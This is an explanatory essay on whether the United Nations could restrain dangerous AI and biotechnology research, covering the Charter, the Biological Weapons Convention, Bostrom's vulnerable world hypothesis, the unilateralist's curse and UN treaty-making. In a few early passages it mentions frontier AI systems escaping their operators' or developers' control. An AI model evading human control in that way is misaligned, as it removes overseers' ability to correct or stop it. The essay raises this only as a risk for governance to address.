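# Could the United Nations control dangerous AI and biotechnology research? Its powers, its limits and proposals for reform

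## The United Nations, and research that could cause a catastrophe

The United Nations (UN) is an association of 193 states, almost every state in the world. It dates from 1945, and under its founding treaty, the United Nations Charter, its first purpose is to maintain international peace and security. Some research in biology and artificial intelligence (AI) could now cause harm on a scale that no single country could contain. Proposals to control such research tend to involve the UN because no other body has a comparable membership. They raise the question of whether the UN could stop a laboratory or a company from doing research that its own government allows.

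The UN Charter does not ordinarily let the UN control research inside a country. Article 2(7) bars it from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", which appear to include what a government lets its scientists do at home. The one exception is Chapter VII, under which the Security Council may find that a situation threatens the peace and then impose measures on a state without its consent. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such measures, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to the leading AI developers. An essay in the United Nations University's *AI Global Governance* series questions whether anyone could persuade American, Chinese or Russian leaders to stop AI programmes that they regard as vital to their security. The United Nations' introductory guide, *UN Structure*, also notes that the organisation has no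 army, levies no taxes and depends on the political will of its members.

### The research in question

Biologists sometimes alter a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, often to learn how a natural outbreak might develop. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford, urged governments to plan for synthetic pathogens more harmful than any natural disease. Other biologists have worked towards mirror-image organisms, whose molecules would mirror those of all known life, as a left glove mirrors a right one. Nobody is known to have made one. A mirror bacterium could be dangerous because immune systems, which recognise microbes partly by molecular shape, might not detect it, and the natural predators of bacteria might not be able to digest it.

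In AI, the concern is frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, including those that developers have not released. Such a system might help somebody make a weapon, or it might escape its operators' control. Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, raised the second concern at the Security Council in October 2024, saying that humans might lose the ability to constrain an AI more intelligent than themselves (UNIDIR, 2024).

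Most of this work is dual-use research, meaning that its results or methods can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A study that shows how a virus might adapt to humans can help a vaccine maker or a terrorist. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, includes both accidental disaster and more destructive weapons among the dangers of new science. Accidents can happen even in laboratories where everyone means well.

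### Where a control can bite

A government could intervene at four points in research that makes a virus spread more easily. It could control the research itself by requiring a licence before an experiment begins. It could allow the work but restrict publication of the methods. It could control the product by banning possession of the resulting virus, or of a weapon that contains it. Or it could forbid only the use of the virus in an attack. AI has roughly the same four points: training a system, publishing its design or its weights (the numbers that training produces, with which anyone can run a copy), possessing or selling the finished system, and using it for a forbidden purpose.

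The choice between controlling research and controlling what follows it depends largely on timing. A ban on use does nothing about a virus that leaks accidentally from a laboratory. An AI system might escape its developers during testing, before there is a product to regulate, and nobody can recall a method once it is published. Only controls on the research itself come early enough to prevent accidents. Later controls still have some value against deliberate misuse, because an attacker has to obtain what the research produced and then use it.

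Most international law applies closer to a weapon's use than to the research behind it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of chemical and biological agents in war, and as customary law it binds even states that never joined the later treaties. The Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack. *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reports that the roster had 649 qualified experts in July 2026. They start work only after someone alleges an attack, long after the research is finished.

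The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The ban on development can cover laboratory research, depending on the purpose of the work. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) explains that the biological and chemical weapons treaties both prohibit work for non-peaceful purposes, whatever the technology. Under that test, a team that creates a dangerous pathogen to design a vaccine has not developed a weapon. International law on AI also tends to address how the technology is used. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotization* (Kunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) surveyed the international law that bears on AI and global security, and focused on the law governing AI's applications. Most earlier legal writing had dealt with autonomous weapons.

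States have mostly committed themselves to openness in publishing research. BWC parties must facilitate the fullest possible exchange of scientific information for peaceful purposes, and the annual information exchanges they agreed in 1986 now include a heading on encouraging the publication of results, according to a background document by the treaty's small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2023). They had good reason, since secrecy in biology breeds suspicion of weapons programmes. But a rule restricting dangerous publications would go against this existing commitment.

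The main examples of restraints on research itself come from other fields. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called for no climate geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, with an exception for small, controlled studies. Rhodes and Kemp treat this as close to a moratorium, though it is not binding and the United States is not a party to the convention. They also discuss the 1976 treaty against hostile environmental modification, which followed American attempts to use the weather as a weapon in Vietnam. That treaty covers only military or other hostile use, yet American research on weather modification had fallen sharply by 1979, and Rhodes and Kemp credit the treaty with curbing it. If they are right, a ban on use can also discourage research. But the war had ended by then too, so the treaty may explain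 only part of the decline.

### What "the UN" consists of

People often speak of the UN as one actor, when its parts have very different powers.

The General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, can discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations, which states are free to ignore. The Security Council, with fifteen members, can make decisions that every UN member has agreed to carry out, including economic sanctions and, as a last resort, military force. The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and can bring to the Council any matter that he or she thinks may threaten the peace. Specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), can set standards and run programmes in their own fields for the states that have joined them. A treaty body can oversee and develop a single treaty among its parties, and may be a permanent organisation or just a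 regular meeting of those parties.

The last two are more independent of the UN than they look. Specialised agencies are autonomous, according to the notes to the United Nations' *UN System Chart*, and the UN can coordinate their work but does not command it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) report to both the Council and the Assembly, but each has its own members and governing bodies.

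The BWC is tied to the UN even more loosely. It belongs to the states that joined it, 185 of them in 2023, although its support unit sits inside the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office. The states have given the convention no organisation of its own, and they pay the whole cost of the support unit, which their 2022 conference enlarged from three people to four. *CWC 20th anniversary* (2017), a post on the specialist blog Arms Control Law, explains that the BWC cannot draw on the UN's central funds or reserves because it is not a UN treaty. Only the parties can add inspections to the BWC, not the Assembly or the Secretary-General. The working group in which they are discussing the matter adopts its report by consensus, so a single objector can hold it up. The convention's main formal tie to the UN's own powers is that a party may ask the Security Council to investigate an alleged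 breach.

### Earlier verdicts on the UN's fitness

Only a few scholars have asked whether this collection of bodies could cope with a threat to humanity as a whole. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential risks to humanity should concern international policymakers*, searched the UN's digital library for mentions of existential risks, which threaten human civilisation or humanity's survival. They found 97, of which 67 concerned nuclear war. Other existential risks hardly appeared. They urged member states to press for action on AI and synthetic biology as they had on nuclear weapons and asteroids. Officials' attitudes may explain some of the neglect. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed people who work on emerging technologies, including UN staff, and found that scepticism was one of the four main themes.

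Boyd and Wilson's finding no longer describes what the UN discusses. The Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, where Secretary-General António Guterres warned of a "catastrophic and existential" threat, according to the Organization for World Peace's *Secretary General Proposes New UN Agency To Mitigate AI Risks*. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reported that the Council and the Assembly both heard calls for closer international scrutiny of AI in September 2025.

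The *UN Global Risk Report* (2024) gives a better indication of capacity than a count of mentions, which measures only attention. It is based on a survey of more than 1,100 people in governments, business, academia and civil society across 136 countries. Respondents ranked biological risks 11th and AI 17th in importance among 28 global risks. They also scored how well prepared multilateral institutions were for each risk. AI got 4.1 and biological risks 4.3, against an average of 4.3 and a best score of 4.8, for inaction on climate change. Averaged over all the risks, institutions scored 4.7 for identifying them and 4.1 for reducing them. These scores are perceptions and the differences are small, but they fit the record of the past few years, in which UN bodies have discussed AI much more often without gaining any power to restrain its development.

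A study by Rhodes and Kemp, first published in 2019, is more useful here because they looked for rules and institutions instead of words. For each hazard that could plausibly kill a tenth of humanity or more, they checked which treaties and organisations dealt with it. They called the development of advanced AI "ungoverned", left to company self-regulation and expert networks. In biology they found broad coverage, but the central treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, had no means of verification (collecting and checking evidence that states were complying). It had a staff of three, compared with about 500 at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. No central body had the power to coordinate responses to catastrophic risks, or the job of foreseeing them.

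Some of this has changed. Rhodes and Kemp complained that the UN's disaster-risk office kept to ordinary natural hazards, but in 2023 that office published *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a paper by Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues on global and existential catastrophes. The General Assembly has since appointed a scientific panel to assess evidence on AI, and governments now meet under UN auspices to discuss how to govern it. "Ungoverned" is still accurate in the sense that no UN rule binds a developer, but it is too strong if discussion and assessment count as governance. *Solutions for frontier AI safety*, which calls for science-driven international cooperation, describes existing efforts as insufficient for the extreme risks of frontier models.

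The gap in biology has also persisted. BWC parties set up their working group in 2022, with compliance and verification on its agenda, and urged it to finish before the end of 2025. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), delegates were still revising the draft report in late August 2026. However, a companion report from CBW Events (2026) makes the fair point that biological weapons have not spread in the way many commentators feared, and that the BWC, though weak, has played a major part in that.

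In *The new geopolitics of converging risks*, a study for the United Nations University, Pauwels (2019) examined how AI combines with biotechnology, cyber tools, robotics and manufacturing to create risks that specialists in any one field may miss. Pauwels argued that the multilateral system had few tools for anticipating such risks and proposed a Global Foresight Observatory, a network of public and private bodies that a UN team would convene to work through possible futures. An essay in the UN Chronicle (United Nations, 2018) argued that the UN operates between states, while these technologies are increasingly in private hands and beyond state control. It added that companies may see little value in a multilateral approach to proprietary technology, and that powerful states may resist one.

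The new panel and the risk survey partly answer the complaint about foresight. The structural complaint still stands, though "beyond state control" describes biology better than frontier AI. A small biology laboratory can do a great deal with equipment it can buy. Most frontier AI work is done by a few large companies, in data centres that their governments could inspect if they chose to. In both fields, the UN has no direct power over the laboratory or the company and has to act through the government, so the problem of a government that does not want to act remains.

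### Five tasks

Whether the UN could control such research depends on several jobs, and a failure at any one of them can undo the others.

Someone must first make a rule that defines which research needs permission and which is banned, clearly enough for a scientist to know how it applies to a particular experiment. The General Assembly could recommend such a rule, but the recommendation would not be binding.

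The rule must then cover every state where the research could realistically go ahead, including powerful states and those that stay out of treaties, though it need not cover all 193 UN members. Even the BWC, with its 185 parties, did not include Israel in 2023.

Somebody must also be able to detect breaches. Detecting them in dual-use research is harder than counting missiles, because a forbidden experiment may use the same rooms, machines and staff as a permitted one.

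When a state is found to have broken the rules, somebody must respond severely enough that the state would rather comply. Within the UN, that power lies mainly with the Security Council.

The work also needs funding every year, including years when nothing goes wrong. In March 2017 the BWC's three depositary states, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, wrote to all the other parties asking them to settle their debts. The arrears came to almost $190,000, and without the money the convention risked losing its support staff after April and its annual meeting in December.

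## Why controls on research need nearly every country

A country that bans a dangerous experiment gains little safety if a laboratory elsewhere carries it out, because a pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system could reach every country wherever it started. This is the basic case for global rather than national control. The number of countries that must take part depends on how many could do the research and how likely each is to do it.

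### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most ambitious version of the case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, such as nuclear weapons. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and nobody can put a ball back.

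An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that glass, metal and a battery were enough to make one. In that case, Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. An American ban on nuclear physics would not have stopped foreign scientists from making the same discovery. An international ban would also risk spreading the secret, since an attacker may learn what to try from any rule precise enough for scientists to follow.

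The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

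- States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very different motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

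Bostrom then distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable. In Type 1, mass destruction becomes easy. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. In Type 2a, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating, as two nuclear powers would if either could escape retaliation by striking first. In Type 2b, many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as greenhouse gas emissions would if the climate were far more sensitive to them. Type 0 is an accident that even well-coordinated actors would not have foreseen. American physicists made this kind of mistake in 1954, when they expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield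 about 6 megatons and it yielded 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technological development because he considers it unrealistic and catastrophic in itself. He concludes that a general ability to protect civilisation would require both extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. He argues that if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to be unable to prevent it.

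He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The argument is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he does not say whether more surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall. The argument is also not specific to the UN, since one superpower able to impose its will on everyone else could fill the same role.

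### The unilateralist's curse

Dangerous research can go ahead even if nobody wants to cause harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty advanced nations could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead. The most optimistic nation has in effect decided for everyone, and its estimate is likely to be too optimistic because it is the most optimistic of twenty.

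If each of n groups independently goes ahead with probability p, the chance that none does is (1−p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1−(1−p)^n. In the paper's model, p depends on how bad the project really is and how widely the groups' estimates vary. For a project whose true value is one standard deviation below zero, each group has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. With only four groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

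Suppose that 20 groups, each in a different country, could perform a dangerous experiment, and that each has an independent 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one proceeds is 64%. A ban that binds 15 of them lowers that chance to 23%, and one that binds 19 lowers it to 5%. The first country to join reduces the risk by about two percentage points and the last by five, so each remaining holdout matters more as the ban spreads.

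The result changes a good deal with the assumed probability:

| Chance that each group proceeds | No ban | Ban binds 15 of 20 | Ban binds 19 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 64% | 23% | 5% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% | 97% | 50% |

A ban that covers three-quarters of the groups that could do the research removes about three-quarters of the risk if each group is very unlikely to proceed, but achieves almost nothing if each is as likely as not to proceed. It therefore matters most that nearly every country takes part when the research is tempting and one project is enough to cause a disaster.

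These figures assume that the groups decide independently, which scientists and governments rarely do. They read the same journals and often consult the same experts, so they may reach the same answer. If all 20 always decided alike, the risk would be the same as for one group, 5% instead of 64%. Talking to each other can also help. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and the pause held until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Even without talking, a careful agent can allow for the curse by asking what a project is probably worth, given that everyone else has declined it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in one version of their model, each of four agents should act only if it estimates the project's value to be at least one standard deviation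 above zero.

But countries' decisions can also affect each other in ways that make matters worse. A government might start a programme because its rivals have stopped and it sees a chance to get ahead. The countries that refuse to join a ban are also unlikely to be a random sample. If the five outside were the only ones that would have done the experiment without a ban, binding the other 15 would change nothing.

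National laws cannot solve this problem, because they only move the decision from scientists to governments, and the government with the highest opinion of the research is the most likely to permit it. An international rule that needs everyone's consent has a related weakness, because a single country can block it. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the Security Council veto as an example. If each of the five permanent members independently had a 5% chance of vetoing a useful measure, the chance of at least one veto would be about 23%.

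A fair objection is that many valuable discoveries and disclosures came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues concede that greater conformity might not have improved the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay that defends unilateral action, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember, and that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case a little recklessness did them good. For most science, the objection seems strong to me.

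 It carries less weight for an experiment that could start a pandemic, where one bad decision could outweigh a great many good ones.

### What kind of public good is a research ban?

Safety from a pandemic is a public good because people benefit from it whether or not they helped to provide it, and one person's safety does not reduce another's. Countries are therefore tempted to leave the effort to others, and no world government can tax them or force them to contribute. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), classifies global public goods by whose effort matters.

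Some global public goods depend on the single best effort. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Others, such as limiting climate change, depend on total effort, so small emitters like Monaco and Montenegro can stay out without much effect (Anomaly, 2009). Weakest-link goods depend on the country that does least. Polio eradication fails if the disease survives in one country, however well all the others have done.

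A table by Barrett, reproduced by the research group AI Impacts (2016), puts bans on biotechnology research in a further class, "mutual restraint", along with nuclear non-proliferation. These goods depend on countries not doing something. A research ban behaves like a weakest-link good when a single breach could cause the catastrophe, but countries tend to fail for different reasons. A country that cannot eradicate polio may need money or vaccines, which others can supply, whereas one that refuses to stop an experiment could comply but has chosen not to. Controls on biology probably face both problems, since some governments lack the capacity to supervise their laboratories and others may not want to. Where the danger comes from many small chances of an accident, total effort matters too, because each country that stops removes some of the risk.

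In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett also explains why agreements among many countries are hard to enforce. Two countries that share a polluted lake can each threaten to resume polluting if the other does. As more countries join, carrying out such a threat may harm the punishing countries more than it benefits them, so nobody believes it. This kind of threat is poorly suited to dangerous research even between two countries, because restarting a hazardous virus experiment in response to a neighbour's would only add to the danger. The penalty has to take some other form, such as lost trade.

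Governments may also disagree about whether a ban is a public good. Barrett extended the idea to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, but Anomaly objected that Barrett had confused what people everywhere want with what a moral theory says they should want. Almost everyone wants to avoid a pandemic, but it is harder to win support for a ban on research that might also produce a vaccine, especially in a country that badly needs the vaccine.

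### Why biology and AI differ

Risky biology is closer to Bostrom's Type 1, because small laboratories in many countries can do it. Frontier AI looks more like Type 2a, because training it takes so much compute that only a few firms in a few states can now do it. Bostrom notes that in a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, the leading developer could have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to somebody less careful.

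At present, a limit on frontier AI training would not need nearly every country, because an agreement between the United States and China alone could cover most of the work. Having few developers makes an agreement easier to draw up, but it does not by itself make the world safe. If two states each have a 40% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 64%, about the same as for 20 states at 5% each. The United States and China each have a strong reason to continue, and fear of the other makes it stronger.

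Some AI safety work does not require restraint. AI Impacts classes the technical problem of making advanced AI safe, taken by itself, as a best-effort good, meaning that one country could solve it and share the answer. But preventing a race, or stopping one country from seizing the benefits, requires mutual restraint.

Cheaper chips or more efficient training methods would let more states and firms build dangerous systems, so a ban would have to cover more countries. The release or theft of a model's weights could have the same effect much faster. AI Impacts also warned that if advanced AI took decades to develop, several more countries might be powerful enough to compete by then.

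Biology could move in the other direction if governments concentrated its supplies. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so laboratories would not need their own machines. He also notes that a new technique may require specialised equipment and expertise for its first few years. During that time, vetting the staff in one type of laboratory could reduce the risk appreciably. Controls that only some countries join may therefore gain time in either field, though AI that coaches inexperienced biologists could shorten it.

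### Is the cure worse than the risk?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else, and he quoted Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the paper on the unilateralist's curse, who had found no strong trend either. This lack of evidence is a real gap in the case, but past weapons are a poor guide to engineered pathogens, which can keep spreading without further effort from the attacker.

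Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. Anyone can imagine an unlikely disaster that more government would prevent, and another that more government would cause, and weighing the two is very hard. He would rather improve governance generally, so that societies get more of its benefits with fewer drawbacks.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is more sympathetic. He proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which says that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even under the semi-anarchic condition, and he treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range. He thinks our ignorance of a danger is weak evidence against it. For example, Admiral William Leahy, an American commander who knew a great deal about explosives, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen used to believe that society should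 pursue basic science aggressively and restrict only its harmful applications. He now doubts that this approach can work forever, but he wants any replacement to preserve most of the benefits of liberal institutions.

Defenders of what they call Enlightenment values (political liberty and open scientific progress) argue that faster research protects people. Better vaccines and protective equipment would reduce the harm from a biological attack even if no one monitored laboratories, and a clumsy ban could delay them. Bans also tend to restrain the law-abiding first. Bostrom agrees that protective technologies should come sooner, and proposes slowing dangerous work relative to them. But protective technologies help only if they arrive in time, and for some technologies attack may remain easier than defence.

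Critics' most serious objection concerns surveillance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officers can send police. He estimates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. Critics reply that governments have carried out many of history's worst mass killings, that a global government with such a system would have no rival to restrain it, and that every ambitious faction would want to capture it. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government could become a single point of failure, and that even an unused surveillance system creates a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

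He answers partly that a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, and that a system people design calmly might be less oppressive than one they build in a panic. He also suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone could use the system, but he leaves open how likely this is to work, which makes it a weak defence against so large a risk of abuse.

Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* adds that repression may create the people whom surveillance is supposed to stop. His main example is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. Bostrom's figures also suggest that the effect might be modest. He estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%,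 because with some technologies one such person would be enough. Ćirković also proposes that experts map possible technologies to identify the dangerous ones before anyone builds them, which is more directly useful for research controls.

The surveillance objection is much weaker against controls on particular kinds of research. Watching everybody makes sense only if almost anybody could cause a catastrophe with ordinary materials. As long as the work needs a specialised laboratory or a large data centre, governments can license the facility, vet its staff and check who buys from its suppliers. Bostrom himself recommends starting with such measures in biology, though he warns that they would cover only some of the dangers and might stop working as the techniques become easier.

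## How the United Nations makes binding rules

A licensing rule for laboratories or data centres in every country could take the form of a General Assembly resolution, a treaty or a Security Council decision. An Assembly resolution is the easiest to pass, but it is not binding.

### General Assembly resolutions

Any member state can propose a resolution. One of the Assembly's six main committees, in which every member has a seat, usually votes on the draft first. The full Assembly considers it later, often in December. Most drafts need only a simple majority of the states voting for or against, so abstentions do not count. Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority for important questions, which include recommendations on international peace and security.

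A draft can therefore pass with the support of a minority of members. On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The 79 supporters made up 58% of the votes for or against, but only 41% of the UN's membership. They included China, India and Brazil, as 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reported. The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December. A rule on dangerous research might well count as a matter of peace and security, in which case 58% would not be enough.

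The Russian draft would not restrain any research. It affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI, supports the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and leaves out military uses. Russia's deputy ambassador said it also opposes a monopoly of AI by a few companies and states. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions and objections that had little to do with safety. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies. The European Union complained that it tried to influence another UN process before the real discussions had begun, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Russia's sponsorship probably lost the draft some votes too. Still, governments divided sharply over a text that would require almost nothing of them, so one that restricted their laboratories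 would be harder to pass.

Even a unanimous vote would not make such a text binding, because the Assembly can make binding decisions only about the UN's own affairs, such as its budget and the creation of new bodies. It used this power in August 2025 to set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, this time by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

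Resolutions can also contribute to customary law, the unwritten rules that states generally follow and regard as law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that Assembly resolutions can be evidence of such a rule, but found that the ones condemning nuclear weapons did not establish one, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. A resolution passed by 79–57 would be weak evidence for the same reason.

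The Assembly has tried to restrain a field of research in this way. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human beings, but states could not agree on whether it should also ban the cloning of embryos for medical research. In March 2005 the Assembly instead adopted a declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions, that called on members to prohibit all human cloning that was incompatible with human dignity. Britain voted against it and said that its support for stem-cell research would not change. Two months later, scientists in Newcastle announced that they had cloned a human embryo.

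The states with the most at stake have also voted against Assembly texts on military AI. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution demanding that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The demand was not legally binding. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of the nine votes against came from nuclear-armed states: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

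Resolutions have achieved more when the leading powers already agreed. In 1963 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles for outer space, and four years later most of them became binding in the Outer Space Treaty, which both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted. A resolution on dangerous research could lead to a treaty in the same way, but only if the states doing the research were willing to accept binding rules.

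### Treaties and the consensus rule

Governments must first agree on a treaty's text. They often do this by consensus, which means that the chair asks whether anyone objects and a single objection blocks the text. A state then normally joins the treaty by signing and ratifying it, often after a vote in its parliament. A state that does neither has no obligations under the treaty, however many others have joined.

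The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement, show how this works in practice. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms, took up the subject in 2013. Most wanted rules, but after eight years the parties had found almost no common ground, and in December 2021 they barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion (Trager 2022, *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*).

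The talks moved faster in 2026. In September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In October 163 states backed an Assembly committee resolution calling for countries to negotiate an instrument. When the convention's review conference met in Geneva in November, 98 states supported binding rules, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

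The conference did not follow the majority. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Government experts now have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. She has a point, because the parties had never before agreed to draft anything, but reaching this agreement took them 13 years, and ratification would add more time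 after the two years of drafting.

The consensus rule formally gives every state a veto. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and it is worse in a large group. If each of 130 states independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, the chance of at least one objection would be about 73%. In practice the veto is most useful to powerful states, because a small country that stands alone may give way under pressure, while Russia or the United States can hold out much longer.

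Consensus does sometimes produce binding law. In 1995 the parties to the same convention agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. The treaty banning chemical weapons also came out of a forum that worked by consensus. Trager's explanation is that arms control generally does not happen when it limits the power of powerful countries. Some of these countries accepted the bans on chemical and biological weapons because they thought other weapons were more effective. Autonomous weapons and frontier AI look more useful to them. On this view, a ban on making mirror bacteria should be easier to agree on than a limit on training AI systems, since mirror bacteria offer no obvious military advantage.

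The rule also makes the states that could most easily wreck a text more likely to comply with it, because the text can't pass unless they accept it. But they may accept it only because it requires little of them.

### Treaties by vote

States can avoid this obstacle by negotiating under rules that allow a vote. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted by a majority to convene a conference on banning nuclear weapons. After about four weeks of negotiation spread over several months, the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. The treaty took effect in January 2021.

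None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty. All nine also boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). The treaty has 75 parties, and another 72 states attended the conference as signatories or observers. The parties called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as AI spreads into command systems.

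Supporters argue that such a treaty can influence states that refuse to join it. Melissa Parke, who leads the main campaign for the ban, noted that Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests a week earlier, and that France had widened its compensation law during the conference. The timing is at most weak evidence that the treaty influenced either country. Both steps concern people harmed by past tests, and neither limits the weapons Britain and France have now.

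A vote can get a treaty text adopted despite one state's objection, but the text may still not become law. In August 1996, India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in a forum that decides by consensus. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it the following month by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can take effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and several still have not. Its drafters chose that condition so that the treaty would cover every state with significant nuclear technology, but it also allows any one of those states to prevent the treaty from taking effect.

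A treaty adopted by vote might still remove part of the risk from biology research, but less if the countries most inclined to do that research stayed out, as they probably would. A treaty on frontier AI adopted the same way would achieve much less without the United States. The US representative told the Security Council in September 2026 that the country opposed global governance of AI development, CNews reported.

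For autonomous weapons, Trager suggests a bargain modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation system. A few states could develop the technology, and would have a reason to police everyone else to keep their special position. States that gave it up would receive security guarantees. The leading AI powers might find such a treaty attractive, but it would leave the most advanced programmes running, so it would help mainly against the spread of dangerous capabilities.

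### Security Council legislation

The Security Council can bind states to a rule they never agreed to, because every member undertakes in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. Before using its powers under Chapter VII, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto. Under Article 103, the duties created by a decision prevail over those in any conflicting treaty.

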